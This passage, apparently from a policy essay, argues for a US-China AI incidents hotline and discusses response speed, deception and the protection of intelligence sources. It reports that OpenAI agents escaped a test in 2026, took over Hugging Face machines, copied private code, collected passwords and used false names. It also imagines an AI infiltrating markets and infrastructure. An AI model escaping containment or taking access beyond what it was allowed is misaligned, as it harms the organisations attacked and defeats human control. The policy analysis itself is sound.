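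Leaders can sometimes calm each other with promises they may be unable to keep. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) mentions a message that General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, sent after learning in 2020 that Chinese commanders feared an American attack. Milley allegedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call before any attack. Only the president could order one, so Milley could not be sure he would be free to give a warning. Ruhl still counts this among the cases where a line seems to have reduced tension.

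### Are AI events too fast for leaders?

Ruhl imagines that China discovers a third country's AI system gathering money on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. He writes that Beijing and Washington "may have only minutes to work together". If so, leaders would be too slow to be of much use. In 1967 Johnson took about an hour to answer even a short message from Kosygin. The existing line between the Chinese and American defence ministries would be slower still, since Karson and Koh report that a call needs 48 hours' notice. By comparison, OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines.

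Leaders are too slow to stop an agent, and should leave that to engineers and automatic controls. They have to decide afterwards who was responsible and whether to retaliate. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days, but nobody identified the attacker until a week after the attack ended. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, that week would have been the dangerous part, and a message from Washington could have arrived in plenty of time.

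The objection is much stronger if governments let AI systems retaliate by themselves. Two automated defences could then attack each other before anyone typed a message. In that case, keeping a human in charge of retaliation would matter more than any channel.

### Deception and intelligence sources

A government could use the channel to lie. The escapes of 2026 have made "our agent got out of a test" a believable excuse, and a government caught spying could give the same excuse. The victim might be able to judge whether it was true from what the intruder took, but not always. OpenAI's agents downloaded files connected with their test, but they also copied private source code and collected passwords to Hugging Face's internal messages, which a spy would want too.

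A third party could also frame an innocent company. According to the Chinese ministry's account, the agents on the German website gave themselves names such as "OpenAI researcher". Anyone could use such a name, including a criminal who wants the United States and China to blame each other.

These are good reasons to believe only what the receiver can check, but not to do without a channel, because governments can lie by any route. If a government claimed over the channel that an incident was an accident, the receiver could ask it to name the company, say when the test began, hand over records that match the victim's, and show that the activity had stopped. An honest government could meet most of these requests from the company's ordinary records. A dishonest one could forge some of this evidence, but the forgery might contain mistakes, and a second "accident" of the same kind would be much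 harder to believe.

The danger to intelligence sources is harder to deal with. If Chinese officials ask about an American AI agent that they discovered by spying on an American company, the company may learn from the question that it is being spied on. They can avoid this if the evidence comes from the victim's own machines, as it did at Hugging Face. Karson and Koh's rule against exchanging intelligence would help here. Each side would also want to leave out exactly how the agent got in, because the other could use an unrepaired weakness against someone else. Account names, addresses and times would usually be enough to identify the agent.

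This works much less well for a threat of sabotage. A government learns about another's secret AI project largely from spies and intercepted messages, and it may lose these sources if it explains why it is alarmed. Without an explanation, the other government may think the threat is a bluff, or be unable to correct a mistake in the evidence. The government making the threat could ask for an inspection of a particular data centre without saying why, but its choice of building might still reveal what it knows.
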